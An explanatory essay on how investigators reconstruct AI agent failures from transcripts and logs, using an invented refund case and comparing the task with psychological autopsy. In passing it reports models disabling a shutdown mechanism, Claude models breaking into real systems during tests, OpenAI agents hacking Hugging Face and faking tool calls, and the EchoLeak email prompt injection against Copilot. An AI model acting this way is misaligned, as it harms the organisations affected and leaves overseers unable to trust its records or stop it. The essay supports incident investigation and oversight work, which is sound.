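# Reconstructing why an AI agent failed from its records, compared with psychological autopsy

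## What investigators are trying to reconstruct

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a search engine, a database or a payment service, and reading the results. Agents now write software, answer customers and run security tests, and sometimes they fail or do harm. Investigators then try to establish where things went wrong and why, using records that are often very long and sometimes access to the model itself. Psychological autopsy is an older attempt at the same sort of reconstruction. A suicide-prevention centre in Los Angeles developed it to help a coroner tell suicides from accidents, and people have argued for decades about how far to believe its results.

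### A refund that went wrong

An invented case makes the basic terms concrete. A customer asks an online shop to take back a pair of headphones that cost $120 and arrived 45 days ago. The shop's current policy gives a full refund within 30 days and half the price after that, so the customer should get $60. An older policy, which nobody removed from the shop's document store, gave full refunds for 60 days. An agent handles the request in six steps:

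1. It looks up the order and finds the price and the delivery date.
2. It searches the document store for the refund policy and reads the outdated one.
3. It works out that the shop owes the customer $120.
4. A checking component, here a second language model, compares that amount with the policy text the agent has passed to it, and approves.
5. The agent drafts a message to the customer and prepares the payment.
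6. It sends $120 through the payment service.

The case is plausible. Amazon Web Services has launched customer-service agents that handle refunds, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026). *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists refunds and charges of more than double the correct amount among the costly actions in agent tests.

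The six steps make up one run, which is a single attempt by an agent at a single task, from the first instruction to the final outcome. The transcript is the ordered text of the run, including its instructions, messages, tool calls and results. A log is a record that the surrounding software makes, such as the document store's entry showing which file it served at step 2, or the payment service's confirmation at step 6. Researchers use the word "log" loosely. Kirgis and colleagues, for example, use it for everything from the agent's inputs to the grading of its output. A log can supply details missing from the transcript. The transcript might contain the text of the old policy without a date, while the log holds the file's name and version.

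Many models also write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act. At step 2 it might read, "The policy allows 60 days, so this order qualifies." If the developer keeps this text, it forms part of the transcript. The model also has internal states, which are the numerical activations it computes as it processes each word. Researchers need special tools to extract information from these states. The chain of thought is no substitute for them, because Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) caution in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that it does not always match the reasoning that produced the action.

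### Four questions about one failure

Someone investigating the refund could be asking what happened, at which step the run went wrong, which factors caused the failure, or whether the agent meant to overpay. People tend to combine these questions into "why did it fail?", but evidence that answers one can leave the others unanswered. Real inquiries have to address several at once, as Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) did in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, after OpenAI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

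To establish what happened, an investigator needs to know both the steps the agent took, which the transcript lists, and what the agent had in front of it. Its instructions may come from the test, the model's provider and the scaffold (the code that assembles the model's prompts and carries out its tool calls). The investigator also has to confirm that the outcome was a failure. Kirgis and colleagues examined τ-Bench Airline, a test in which agents staff an airline's customer-service desk, and found errors in 25 of its 50 tasks. In nine, the official answer conflicted with the policy the agent had received; eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions; and eight had faults in the database or the grading. When the researchers removed those tasks, the share of tasks that a model completed on all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, averaged across 13 models. Anyone searching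 the failed runs for the agent's mistake would often have been looking for one it hadn't made. In the refund case, if the new policy had not yet taken effect that day, $120 was correct and the agent doesn't need fixing.

Outcomes can also mislead about safety. On the same test, two older models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo, scored about the same, but only the transcripts showed that customers could talk GPT-4 Turbo into breaking the policy about four times as often.

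Suppose the overpayment is real. The money leaves at step 6, but repairing that step wouldn't help, because the payment service correctly carried out the instruction it received. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the visible mismatch at the end of a run the final failure symptom, and distinguishes it from the decisive step, where the run turned toward failure. Failure attribution is the task of identifying that step and the component responsible for it. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) looks for the earliest step whose error ultimately causes the failure. Here that would be step 2, though researchers dispute the definition and one could argue for step 4.

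The same work scores attributions in two ways. Step accuracy counts how often the investigator names the right step, and agent accuracy counts how often the named step belongs to the right component. Someone who picks step 3, the calculation, has the right component but the wrong step. That may be enough to assign blame, since it points to the team that runs the refund agent rather than the team that runs the checker. It isn't enough to guide a repair, because an engineer who believes the calculation failed will change arithmetic that was never broken, and the next customer will get the wrong amount as well. A careful reader would soon catch the error in a six-step run, but runs can last dozens or hundreds of steps, and *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes tracing them by hand as prohibitively expensive and prone to inconsistency.

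That work also assumes that a single early decision introduces the fatal error. An investigator looking for causal factors does not make this assumption. A causal factor is anything whose absence would have made the failure less likely, and it may lie outside the run. Ezell and colleagues take the idea from accident investigation in fields such as aviation, where analysts trace a crash from the pilot's error back to the organisation's practices. They sort the causes of agent incidents into system factors (training, the developer's standing instructions, the scaffold), contextual factors (the task, the tools, the information available) and cognitive errors (flaws in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts). Cognitive errors are the most immediate cause of the harm, but they result from the other two kinds of factor. The term "cognitive error" refers to observable flaws in behaviour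 and does not imply a human-like mental state.

Their scheme yields at least three findings on the refund. The old policy was still in the document store, which is a contextual factor. The checker had no source of its own and could only compare the agent's figure with the document the agent had used, which is a system factor. If the old policy carried a date that the agent overlooked, that is a cognitive error of observation. These findings call for different repairs by different people. Whoever maintains the documents can quickly delete the old policy, while retraining the model to notice dates is a job for its developer. Blame is also divided among them, which fits poorly with the search for one decisive step. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* acknowledges that several steps in a run may qualify and chooses the earliest by convention.

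None of this establishes what the agent intended. In a second version of the run, the agent might find both policies, recognise the newer one as binding, and use the old one anyway because a full refund will end the conversation sooner. The tool calls from step 3 onward could be identical. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on "model forensics", classes a bad action as misalignment if the system knew it was violating the user's intent and went ahead, and as a mistake if it caused harm without realising. The difference determines which repair will work. A simple fix, such as a filter that hides expired documents, is enough for a confused agent, but an agent that knowingly picks the convenient policy may find a way round the filter. Investigators would also have to ask what else the same model would do elsewhere. Whether the agent knew is therefore the most important question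 for judging whether a model is safe, and also the hardest, because many motives fit the same behaviour.

Investigators have both overdiagnosed and underdiagnosed misalignment. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* collects ten cases in which alarming behaviour turned out to have a more innocent explanation. In one, models disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, which looked like self-preservation, but the behaviour disappeared when researchers made clear that the shutdown instruction took priority over the task. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, made the opposite error. In July 2026 it disclosed that its models had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests that a misconfiguration had left open to the internet. It described the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models kept writing that the internet was simulated. After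 a fuller analysis, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had read the evidence selectively, and it conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said. Anthropic calls both faults misalignment, but selective reading fits poorly with a definition that depends on what the system knew. A two-way split between misalignment and operational failure is therefore probably too coarse for some real cases.

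### An older practice with the same structure

Theodore Curphey, the chief medical examiner-coroner of Los Angeles County, faced deaths that could have been accidents or suicides, and he asked Edwin Shneidman, Robert Litman and Norman Farberow of the Los Angeles Suicide Prevention Center for help. Kreuze, Merwin and colleagues (2026), in *Psychological autopsy studies of physician and nurse suicide*, trace psychological autopsy to that request. Investigators interview relatives and others who knew the person, and study police, medical and personal records, to reconstruct what the person had in mind at the time of death. Kaya, Erdem and colleagues (2026) argue in *The epistemology of death* that intention may matter as much as the physical cause in such cases, but that investigators can only infer it from indirect signs, by a method whose reliability and validity remain in dispute. In the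 refund case too, investigators know how things ended, have only indirect evidence, and cannot question the subject as it was at the time. A company can show the model its old transcript and ask what it was doing, but the answer comes from a new computation, and Anthropic found that the phrasing of such questions changed the replies.

### Agreement and correctness

One basic test of any reconstruction is whether two people who study the same records come to the same conclusion. Counting how often they agree overstates their success, because two people who answered at random would agree some of the time. Chance-corrected agreement takes that share out. The best-known measure is kappa:

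$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{expected agreement}}{1 - \text{expected agreement}}$$

Suppose two raters each read the same 100 failed runs and judge whether the failure began with something the agent did. Each says yes in 70 runs, and they give the same answer in 90. If each had said yes at random in 70% of runs, both would be expected to say yes in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of runs and no in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, so the expected agreement is 58%. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.32 / 0.42, or about 0.76. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, find it more intuitive to think in terms of disagreements. In this example, chance alone would have produced 42, and the raters had 10, about a quarter as many.

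Kappa is known to fall when one answer is very common, even if raw agreement stays the same. Suppose the raters each blame the agent in 95 runs out of 100 and again agree in 90. Expected agreement is now 90.5%, because two raters who say yes this often would usually agree by chance, and kappa comes out at about −0.05. Because kappa depends so heavily on how common each answer is, Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, warn that kappas from different studies should be compared only in broad terms.

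Cohen's kappa, the version worked out above, is for two raters. Studies with more raters often report Krippendorff's alpha, which uses the same scale, works with any number of raters and can be used when some answers are missing. Zapf, Castell and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*, rate it and Fleiss' kappa as the most flexible measures. Alpha estimates chance agreement from the pooled answers of all raters, with a small correction for sample size. In the 70% example, it differs from kappa only in the third decimal place.

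Both numbers measure whether raters agree (reliability), so a high kappa does not establish that they are right (validity). Two investigators might both blame step 6 of the refund, because that is where the money left, and lead the shop to repair the wrong thing. Testing validity requires a standard independent of the raters' judgement, and Geijer and colleagues note that fields built on subjective ratings often have none. Much research on failure attribution uses human annotations as its standard and reports how often a method matches them. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* describes such annotations as often ambiguous, since picking the decisive step can take expertise in the task. Where they are ambiguous, a high accuracy score mostly means that the method agrees with the annotators.

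## What counts as the turning point

Two people who name different decisive steps may have read the run differently, or they may mean different things by "decisive". Researchers have defined the term in several ways, and in the refund case these definitions lead to three different steps.

Suppose the shop could restart the refund from any point as often as it liked and count how many runs end with the customer getting $60. The agent opens the outdated policy in four runs out of ten. Runs that use the current policy always succeed, and so do half of those that use the outdated one, mostly because the checker asks which version of the policy it has received. The chance of success is therefore 0.80 at the start (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5) and 0.50 after step 2. Once the checker has approved $120, a 0.10 chance remains because the agent sometimes spots the date while drafting its message to the customer.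 After step 6, the chance is 0. Steps 1, 3 and 5 don't change it.

### From the first mistake to the point of no return

The simplest rule is to mark the first visible mistake, which here is step 2. But long runs contain many mistakes, and some do no harm. *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) counted 295 mistakes in 44 failed runs of Magentic-One, a system in which a coordinator directs specialised agents that browse the web, read files and run code. Annotators also need a rule for what counts as a mistake. *TrajAudit* (Wang, Xie and Huo, 2026) told its annotators to ignore wrong hypotheses that the agent was still exploring, and to mark a step only once the agent had settled on a flawed direction.

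Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tried to separate the mistakes that matter by asking what a correction would have done. Replace the action at step *t* with a correct one, keep everything before it, and adjust the later steps accordingly. If the run now succeeds, the mistake was decisive. Where several mistakes pass the test, the earliest counts:

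$$t^* = \min\{t : \text{step } t \text{ is a mistake, and correcting it turns failure into success}\}$$

For the refund, this again gives step 2. But the test is weaker than it looks, because Zhang and colleagues adjust the later steps "to ensure correctness". If everything afterwards goes right, correcting even a harmless mistake ends in success. Wang and colleagues, who adopt the definition, require only that some alternative at step *t* would have led to success. Read literally, that makes step 1 of the refund decisive, because a rerun from step 1 succeeds four times out of five, even though the agent did nothing wrong there. In practice, the definition depends on the annotator's judgement of what was a mistake.

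Zhang and colleagues' instructions to annotators also differ from the formula. Annotators first chose the agent that made the most serious mistake, then one of that agent's steps. An annotator who thought the checker's approval was a worse mistake than the agent's choice of document would have marked step 4, even though step 2 came earlier.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, look for the point at which failure becomes inevitable:

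$$t^* = \min\{t : \text{every feasible continuation after step } t \text{ fails}\}$$

That is step 6, when the money leaves. They add a rule that if a later component has the explicit job of catching an error and misses it, the missed check is the decisive step, because until then the run could still have been saved. Applying this rule requires knowing the component's job, which the transcript may not state. If the refund checker's job includes making sure the policy is current, the decisive step under this rule is step 4, although the formula gives step 6 because one run in ten still recovers. If its job is only to compare the amount with the text, it did that correctly and the rule doesn't apply.

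Barke and colleagues use a similar-sounding definition, the earliest failure from which the agent does not recover. It depends on whether the agent did recover, not whether it could have, so it gives step 2. They checked the definition against Who&When, Zhang and colleagues' dataset, and describe a run in which the system had recovered from the marked failure. The coordinator had switched from the web-browsing agent to the file-reading one, and the run became unrecoverable only later, when an agent invented a file path. Under the labelling instructions in *SearchAuditor* (2026), a system for diagnosing failed search agents, a step stays decisive even if recovery remained possible, on the grounds that almost any failed run could in principle have been rescued later.

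### The largest drop

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, avoid judging the text at all. They measure the chance of success by replay, which means restoring the state before a chosen step and letting the same agent continue. If $V_t$ is the chance of success after step *t*, the decisive step is the one with the largest drop:

$$t^* = \arg\max_t \,(V_{t-1} - V_t)$$

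In the refund, the chance falls by 0.30 at step 2, 0.40 at step 4 and 0.10 at step 6, so step 4 is decisive because it has the largest drop.

| Definition | Decisive step in the refund |
|---|---|
| First visible mistake | 2 |
| Earliest mistake whose correction brings success (Zhang and colleagues) | 2 |
| Earliest failure from which the agent does not recover (Barke and colleagues) | 2 |
| Missed check (role rule of Chen and colleagues) | 4, if the checker had to confirm the version |
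| Largest drop in the chance of success (Shen and colleagues) | 4 |
| Failure inevitable (formula of Chen and colleagues) | 6 |

The three drops add up to 0.80, the run's starting chance of success, so Shen and colleagues read each drop as a share of responsibility, here 37.5%, 50% and 12.5%. But the drops would add up to 0.80 whatever had caused the failure, because the middle terms cancel in (0.80 − 0.50) + (0.50 − 0.10) + (0.10 − 0). The shares show when the run's prospects fell, but they don't establish that the step with the biggest share caused the failure.

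Suppose the shop installs a checker that approves everything. The transcript of the failed run could be the same word for word, but the chance of success now starts at 0.64, falls to 0.10 when the agent opens the outdated policy, and doesn't change at step 4. The decisive step moves to step 2, and the checker is no longer blamed because it can't catch any errors. The role rule of Chen and colleagues would still identify the checker if catching the error was its job.

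The definitions also identify different steps in real runs. Shen and colleagues studied 47 failures by a coding agent on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems, and replayed each an average of 331 times from various points. In one, the largest drop in success came when the agent ran an ordinary file search and turned to the wrong part of the code. Success fell from 9 of 32 replays to none. A reader looking for mistakes could easily miss such a step. It was typical of the decisive steps, 81% of which only read something, while 6% edited code. A human annotator looked for the first mistake in 30 of these runs and named a step in 23, but only two of those steps matched the one with the largest drop.

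### Where a single answer breaks down

Sometimes two errors are each enough to cause the failure. Suppose the order record also wrongly shows that the headphones arrived 20 days ago instead of 45. Under the current policy, a 20-day-old order gets a full refund, so the wrong date would lead to a $120 refund even if the agent had opened the right document. Correcting only one of the errors would still leave the overpayment, so this run has no decisive step under the definition of Zhang and colleagues. Methods that divide credit among agents by removing them one at a time have the same weakness. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how an agent's credit falls to zero when a duplicate covers the same role.

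Either the wrong delivery date or the outdated policy would have caused the failure on its own, which philosophers call overdetermination. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's theory of actual causation handles such cases by letting the test change other facts as well, within limits. If the delivery date is corrected, the outcome depends on which policy the agent opened, so the outdated policy was a cause. By the same reasoning, so was the wrong date. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) cites the theory as inspiration for scoring steps by trial repairs, but its score replaces one step at a time and so leaves out the part that deals with overdetermination. Halpern and Pearl's theory supports the ordinary judgement that both errors mattered, but it does not pick one of them as the turning point.

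Other errors do harm only in combination. In the original refund, the customer would have received $60 if either the agent had opened the current policy or the checker had questioned the old one. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, points out that testing one step at a time gives misleading results for such pairs. Each error looks fully responsible when the other is held in place, so the blame adds up to about twice the total, yet each can look irrelevant when the other step is run afresh. Shah's remedy is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result. Each error's share is the average amount it raises the failure rate when it is added, taken over every possible order of adding the errors.

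Applied to steps 2 and 4 of the refund, this needs four failure rates:

- 20% when the run is free to go either way at both steps
- 50% when the agent has to open the outdated policy
- 36% when the checker has to approve whatever it receives (0.4 × 0.9)
- 90% when both happen

The outdated policy adds 30 points if it comes first and 54 if it comes second, an average of 42. The approval adds 16 if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, an average of 28. By these averages, most of the blame lies with step 2. The drops in order of time, 30 and 40 points, add up to the same 70 but put most of the blame on step 4.

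Including the payment changes the shares again, because forcing $120 through at step 6 guarantees failure whatever came before. Step 6 then gets 49 of the full 80 points, the policy 19 and the approval 12. Yet Shah, who also uses a refund as an example, calls it a category error to blame the step that issued the money. Someone therefore has to decide which steps are candidates before applying the formula. Equal shares can also hide how many errors the shop needs to fix. Two errors get half the blame each whether either one is enough to cause failure or both are needed, but the shop has to fix both in the first case and only one in the second. Shah has tested the method on small artificial models with a known cause, where it gave the two steps behind one failure shares of 0.44 and 0.45.

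Omissions are harder still, because they may not occur at any particular step. Suppose the agent tells the customer that a colleague will be in touch, and ends the conversation without paying the refund. The correct refund did not become impossible at any step. One could blame the agent for not paying, the checker for not asking, or a manager for not following up. A purely counterfactual test would count all three, since any of them could have prevented the failure. Choosing among them requires a view about who was supposed to act, which Chen and colleagues' role rule supplies.

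Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, examined 596 failed runs in which an agent staffed an airline or retail service desk. They looked for an action after which the correct outcome could no longer be reached, and found one in only 66 runs (11.1%). In the rest they marked the point where the agent gave up, which they acknowledge is a convention. A language model asked to find the decisive step matched their label in 41% of one set of airline runs, and in 85% once they told it about the convention. The share of failures with a verifiable decisive step varied from 0% to 87.4% across the agents and tests they examined, so 11.1% is not a general rate.

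Random sampling complicates every definition, because an agent may act differently each time it is run from the same state. "It would have succeeded" becomes a probability, and someone has to choose a threshold. Failure may never become certain before an irreversible act, because a small chance of recovery remains. Shen and colleagues count a run as lost once they are 95% confident that its chance of success is below 0.15 and stays there. With enough replays, that would put the refund's point of no return at step 4 instead of step 6. Shah chooses the latest step at which redoing the decision still rescues the run measurably often. That would almost always be step 6 with a hundred replays per step, but usually step 4 with eight, because a 10% chance of rescue is too small to detect with so few.

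The largest drop is no easier to identify. If the shop ran 32 replays at each point, chance alone would make step 2 look worse than step 4 more than a quarter of the time. Shen and colleagues simulated repeats of their own measurements and recovered the same decisive step in only 28% of the simulations. In 30 of the 47 failures they studied, no single step accounted for half of the loss. They conclude that asking for one step "forces a point onto a slope", and recommend scoring a proposed step by how much of the loss occurs around it. That seems right for gradual failures, though their figures come from one family of models working on one kind of task.

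### How far human annotators agree

Zhang and colleagues divided 184 failures among three experts, who spent a total of 84 hours on them. The experts marked between 15% and 30% of their own labels as uncertain, and some disagreement remained when they voted on one another's uncertain cases. Zhang and colleagues attribute this partly to the difficulty of ranking mistakes by severity, which they say is sometimes subjective. The three experts then discussed the cases until they reached a consensus.

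Chen and colleagues followed a similar procedure with 220 failures and measured agreement before the discussion. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.72 for the responsible component and 0.64 for the step, meaning that annotators disagreed about the component 28% as often as expected by chance, and about the step 36% as often. Alpha accounts for chance agreement, so having more steps than components to choose from does not alone explain the difference. The final labels were unanimous, but because the annotators agreed on them after a discussion, they do not show what a new reader would conclude. The annotators divided the runs among themselves, and Chen and colleagues do not report how many runs more than one person labelled independently, so the alphas may be based on a small part of the set.

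*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which three experts each read all 289 runs and marked every step that contributed to the failure. Of the steps that anyone marked, all three experts marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%. These figures are not comparable with an alpha for one decisive step, since a thorough annotator will mark more steps than a sparing one. The paper argues that many of the differences are legitimate. For example, an expert who expects the agents to search the web first will see different steps as wrong than an expert who accepts starting with code. But some of the steps marked by only one expert may be that expert's mistakes, and the percentages alone can't separate these from legitimate differences.

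Other studies report higher agreement, but on narrower questions. Barke and colleagues report a mean kappa of 0.89 on 30 runs, which appears to measure agreement on the type of failure, such as misreading a tool's output, rather than on the decisive step. Wang and colleagues obtained a kappa of 0.78 for the earliest decisive step. They also resumed 30 runs after correcting the marked step, and all 30 succeeded, though they note that this doesn't prove the step was the only cause. But before labelling, they cut 500 candidates to 102. They removed unclear tasks and unfair tests, and then every run that failed more than one test, because several failures make it hard to identify a single decisive step. Agreement on an unfiltered set of failures would probably be lower.

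## What the records contain and what they leave out

Applying any definition of the decisive step requires knowing what input each component had when it acted. In the refund case, the checker approved $120 at step 4. It may have overlooked the old policy's date in the text it received, or the agent may have passed on only the sentence about 60 days, without the date. The checker's output could be the word "approved" in either case, so only a record of its input would show which happened.

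### From the model's input to the system's documentation

A language model carries nothing over from one call to the next. For each call, the scaffold assembles a new text from the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the task, some or all of the earlier messages and the latest tool results. The exact input therefore shows what information about the run was available to the model, but not which parts of it affected the answer. A date, for example, can be in the input and have no effect. Kirgis and colleagues warn that the input can be difficult to reconstruct afterwards because several parties supply pieces of it.

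The model's output is the best evidence of what the agent set out to do, including plans it never carried out. The chain of thought can reveal a false assumption, such as "this is the current policy", but it only suggests what produced the action and doesn't prove it. The output also can't confirm what the agent actually did, because an agent that writes "I have refunded $60" may have sent a different amount or nothing.

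Tool calls and their results show what the agent requested and what it got back, but usually not the state of the tool. At step 2 of the refund, the search returned the old policy, but we would need the document store's own records to find out whether it also held the new one that day. Ezell and colleagues advise developers to record a tool's state, such as the contents of a shopping cart, before, during and after the agent uses it. Even snapshots of everything an agent saw in a browser may not show whether someone had agreed to a data-collection policy in an earlier session.

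Software and infrastructure logs come from outside the agent, so they can contradict its account. The payment service's confirmation shows that $120 left the shop, and when, but not why the agent asked for that amount. These logs also cover only the events that engineers decided in advance to record. For test runs, Kirgis and colleagues want the log to include the grader's input, scoring rules and decision as well, because a brittle matching rule or an inconsistent AI judge can make correct behaviour look like a failure.

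The model's version and sampling settings explain little on their own, but investigators need them to run the agent again under the same conditions. The settings include the temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are, and sometimes a seed, which fixes the random draws. Investigators can also use the version to group incidents involving the same system, or to notice that failures began after an update.

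System documentation covers the design, the code, the training and the history of changes. It shows what each component was meant to do, but not whether it worked as designed. Even the developer's documentation may not identify the cause of a failure. After an April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, OpenAI knew what it had changed but could say only that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have combined to produce the problem.

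### Matching records to causes

Ezell and colleagues link these records to their three classes of causal factor. System factors stay the same from one use of the agent to the next, so a single factor can cause many similar incidents. In May 2025, for example, a change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to bring up alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations.

Contextual factors are specific to a particular use of the agent. The task may be vague or contain conflicting instructions, a tool may be unavailable or have more privileges than the job needs, and information may be missing, misleading or malicious. It can be hard to tell contextual factors from system factors, and Ezell and colleagues recommend choosing whichever category suggests a useful fix.

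Ezell and colleagues illustrate the four kinds of cognitive error with an agent that adds payments to a web application:

- **Observation:** it overlooks existing code and plans to write a duplicate.
- **Understanding:** it fails to realise that a subscription means charging the customer repeatedly.
- **Decision-making:** it builds its own form for card details when a safer ready-made one exists.
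- **Action execution:** it leaves out the code for handling errors.

Their scheme matches records to factors roughly as follows:

| Record | Factors it can help to detect |
|---|---|
| System prompt, scaffold logs, documentation, change history, system code | System |
| User's prompts, outside information such as web pages, details of tools and their errors | Contextual |
| Reasoning, responses and actions, times and identifiers | All three |
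| Model version, seed and temperature, access to the model | All three, mainly by reconstructing the incident |

Investigators have to read these rows together. The scheme lists outside information only under contextual factors, but to show that the refund agent overlooked a date, investigators need the document that contained it. They also need the system prompt to show that an agent disobeyed it.

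Ezell and colleagues apply the scheme to EchoLeak, a weakness that security researchers discovered in the Microsoft 365 Copilot assistant. An email with hidden instructions could make Copilot disclose private data. Public information was enough to suggest a factor in each class: filters that missed the attack, a malicious email in the inbox, and some error in how Copilot handled it. But it didn't show whether Copilot had failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's request, or had identified them as malicious and complied anyway. To find out, investigators would need the email as Copilot received it, the intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning, and documentation of Microsoft's defences.

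Some causes of a failure do not appear in the records of the run. A transcript can show an agent cheating on a task, but not whether the model had often cheated during training. METR, which evaluates AI models, wants outside investigators to be able to interview staff, run the models involved, and search training data for similar incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

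### An experiment with incomplete records

Chen and colleagues measured how much harder incomplete records make it to work out why an agent failed. To build their dataset, TraceElephant, they collected 380 runs of three systems on public test tasks, of which 220 failed. Captain-Agent, which assembles a new team of agents for each task, accounted for 85 of the failures, Magentic-One for 91, and SWE-Agent, a single agent that repairs software, for 44.

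A small program placed between each system and its language model collected the records. It copied every request and reply, including the sampling settings, and required no changes to the agents. It also captured tool calls and results where it could observe them. In the refund case, such a program would record the agent's request to pay $120 and the reply the agent received, but not the payment service's internal log.

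They then had a language model, GPT-4o by default, name the responsible component and the decisive step in each failed run. One method gave the model the whole record at once, and the other let it work as an agent and look up individual steps as needed. In both, the model also received the correct answer to the task or the results of the software tests. The researchers repeated the exercise after removing the inputs to each step, the metadata (the task, the configuration of the agents, and the system's design and code), or both.

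| Records available | Whole record at once: component | Whole record at once: step | Looking up steps: component | Looking up steps: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 62% | 28% | 66% | 30% |
| Without metadata | 55% | 21% | 57% | 23% |
| Without inputs | 54% | 18% | 56% | 19% |
| Without either | 51% | 16% | 54% | 17% |

The better method named the right step in about 66 of the 220 runs with complete records and in about 37 with outputs alone. Chen and colleagues report this difference of 13 percentage points as a relative improvement of 76%. Removing the inputs lowered accuracy more than removing the metadata. Removing both was only slightly worse than removing the inputs, probably because the two overlap. For example, the task usually appears in both.

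The component at fault was easier to identify from outputs alone than the step. An investigator can often guess the component from how the work was divided, but identifying the step depends on knowing what information each component had. Chen and colleagues point out that outputs without inputs show the order of events but not what each component received. A reader therefore can't tell whether a component reasoned badly or received incomplete or altered information from an earlier one.

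Each comparison uses the same runs and the same labels, so differences between the runs can't explain the drop. But the annotators had complete records when they chose those labels, and where the outputs alone point to a different step, their choice still counts as correct. GPT-4o is also an old model, and a stronger one might infer more of what is missing or make better use of complete records. Without the correct answer to the task, which an investigator may not have, accuracy at identifying the step fell from 30% to 26% even with complete records.

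Who&When, the earlier dataset of 184 failures, contains only outputs. Chen and colleagues conclude that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21% of those failures (about 39) from the records provided. They don't explain how they judged this, but they illustrate it with one adapted case, in which they restored the missing inputs by rerunning the original system. Most of the ambiguity then disappeared, although inputs from a new run may not match those from the failed run.

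### How records go missing or mislead

Long runs can produce more text than a model can take in at once, so many scaffolds drop older messages or replace them with a summary. A transcript that preserves every message then includes text that was missing from the model's input at later steps. Suppose an early message in the refund case had announced the new policy, and the scaffold had removed it before step 2. A reader of the full transcript would blame the agent for ignoring a notice that was no longer in its input. If the developer had kept only a summary of the early messages, a reader might not learn that the notice existed.

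Other gaps are accidental. In the Hugging Face investigation, Wijk and colleagues took 100 random messages from the agents' shared message board and searched the transcripts for the action that posted each one. They estimated that their roughly 1,300 transcripts captured a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. They could make this estimate only because the board gave them a second record of the same events. Most transcripts lacked a small part of the run, partly because of resets of the containers, the isolated environments in which the agents worked. An unknown share were cut off early, which can make it look as if the agent stopped on its own.

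The transcripts also had approximate start and end times but no timestamps for individual actions. The order of steps within one run is clear without them, but when hundreds of runs influence one another, an investigator may be unable to tell which agent acted first. OpenAI said it could not recover the timestamps within the available time and computing budget, so the investigators estimated them and checked their method against exact times for 20 tool calls.

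Outsiders often can't see an agent's reasoning. Some developers show users only a summary, and public incident databases, which rely on news articles and voluntary reports, usually don't have the reasoning at all. Wijk and colleagues could read the raw text, but OpenAI limited their published account to thirty verbatim extracts, and they had to paraphrase others. A judgement about intent may depend on the exact wording, and readers of a paraphrase have to trust the investigators about that.

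Records also expire. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which the companies stored nothing by default. If a customer of the headphone shop disputes a refund after six weeks, the transcript may be gone. Ezell and colleagues recommend a default period that developers can extend once an investigation begins, with longer storage for agents that do riskier work, such as making purchases from a user's account. Privacy is a reason to store less, because complete records contain whatever users typed and whatever the agent read. Removing names and account numbers protects people, but it can remove the detail that explains an error.

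An agent may even be able to alter the evidence. Wijk and colleagues estimate that over 7% of the Hugging Face transcripts contained tool calls that agents had faked. A log in a system the agent can't write to is therefore better evidence than a record it can alter.

Intact records can still be hard to compare because developers divide runs into steps differently. Some Magentic-One runs in Who&When have almost 80 steps, although Chen and colleagues counted an average of 28.8 calls to a language model. The dataset splits the choice of which agent speaks next into several steps. An attribution that is two steps off may therefore be trivial in one dataset but serious in another. Kirgis and colleagues call for compatible log formats, though they think the current variety of formats has helped the field avoid settling too early on a poor one.

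### Logging duties and standards

The main European logging duty, *Article 12* of the EU AI Act, has not yet taken effect. It requires high-risk AI systems to allow automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, and to monitoring the system once it is in use. Under the Act as amended in July 2026 by *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the duty applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses in Annex III, which include screening job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems under Annex I, which covers products subject to existing safety law. The duty depends on how a system is used, whether or not it is an agent, so the refund agent would probably fall outside the rule.

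Article 12 of the EU AI Act does not specifically require developers to record a model's exact input, its reasoning or its tool calls. Its only detailed list of logging requirements covers remote biometric identification, such as matching faces against a database. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

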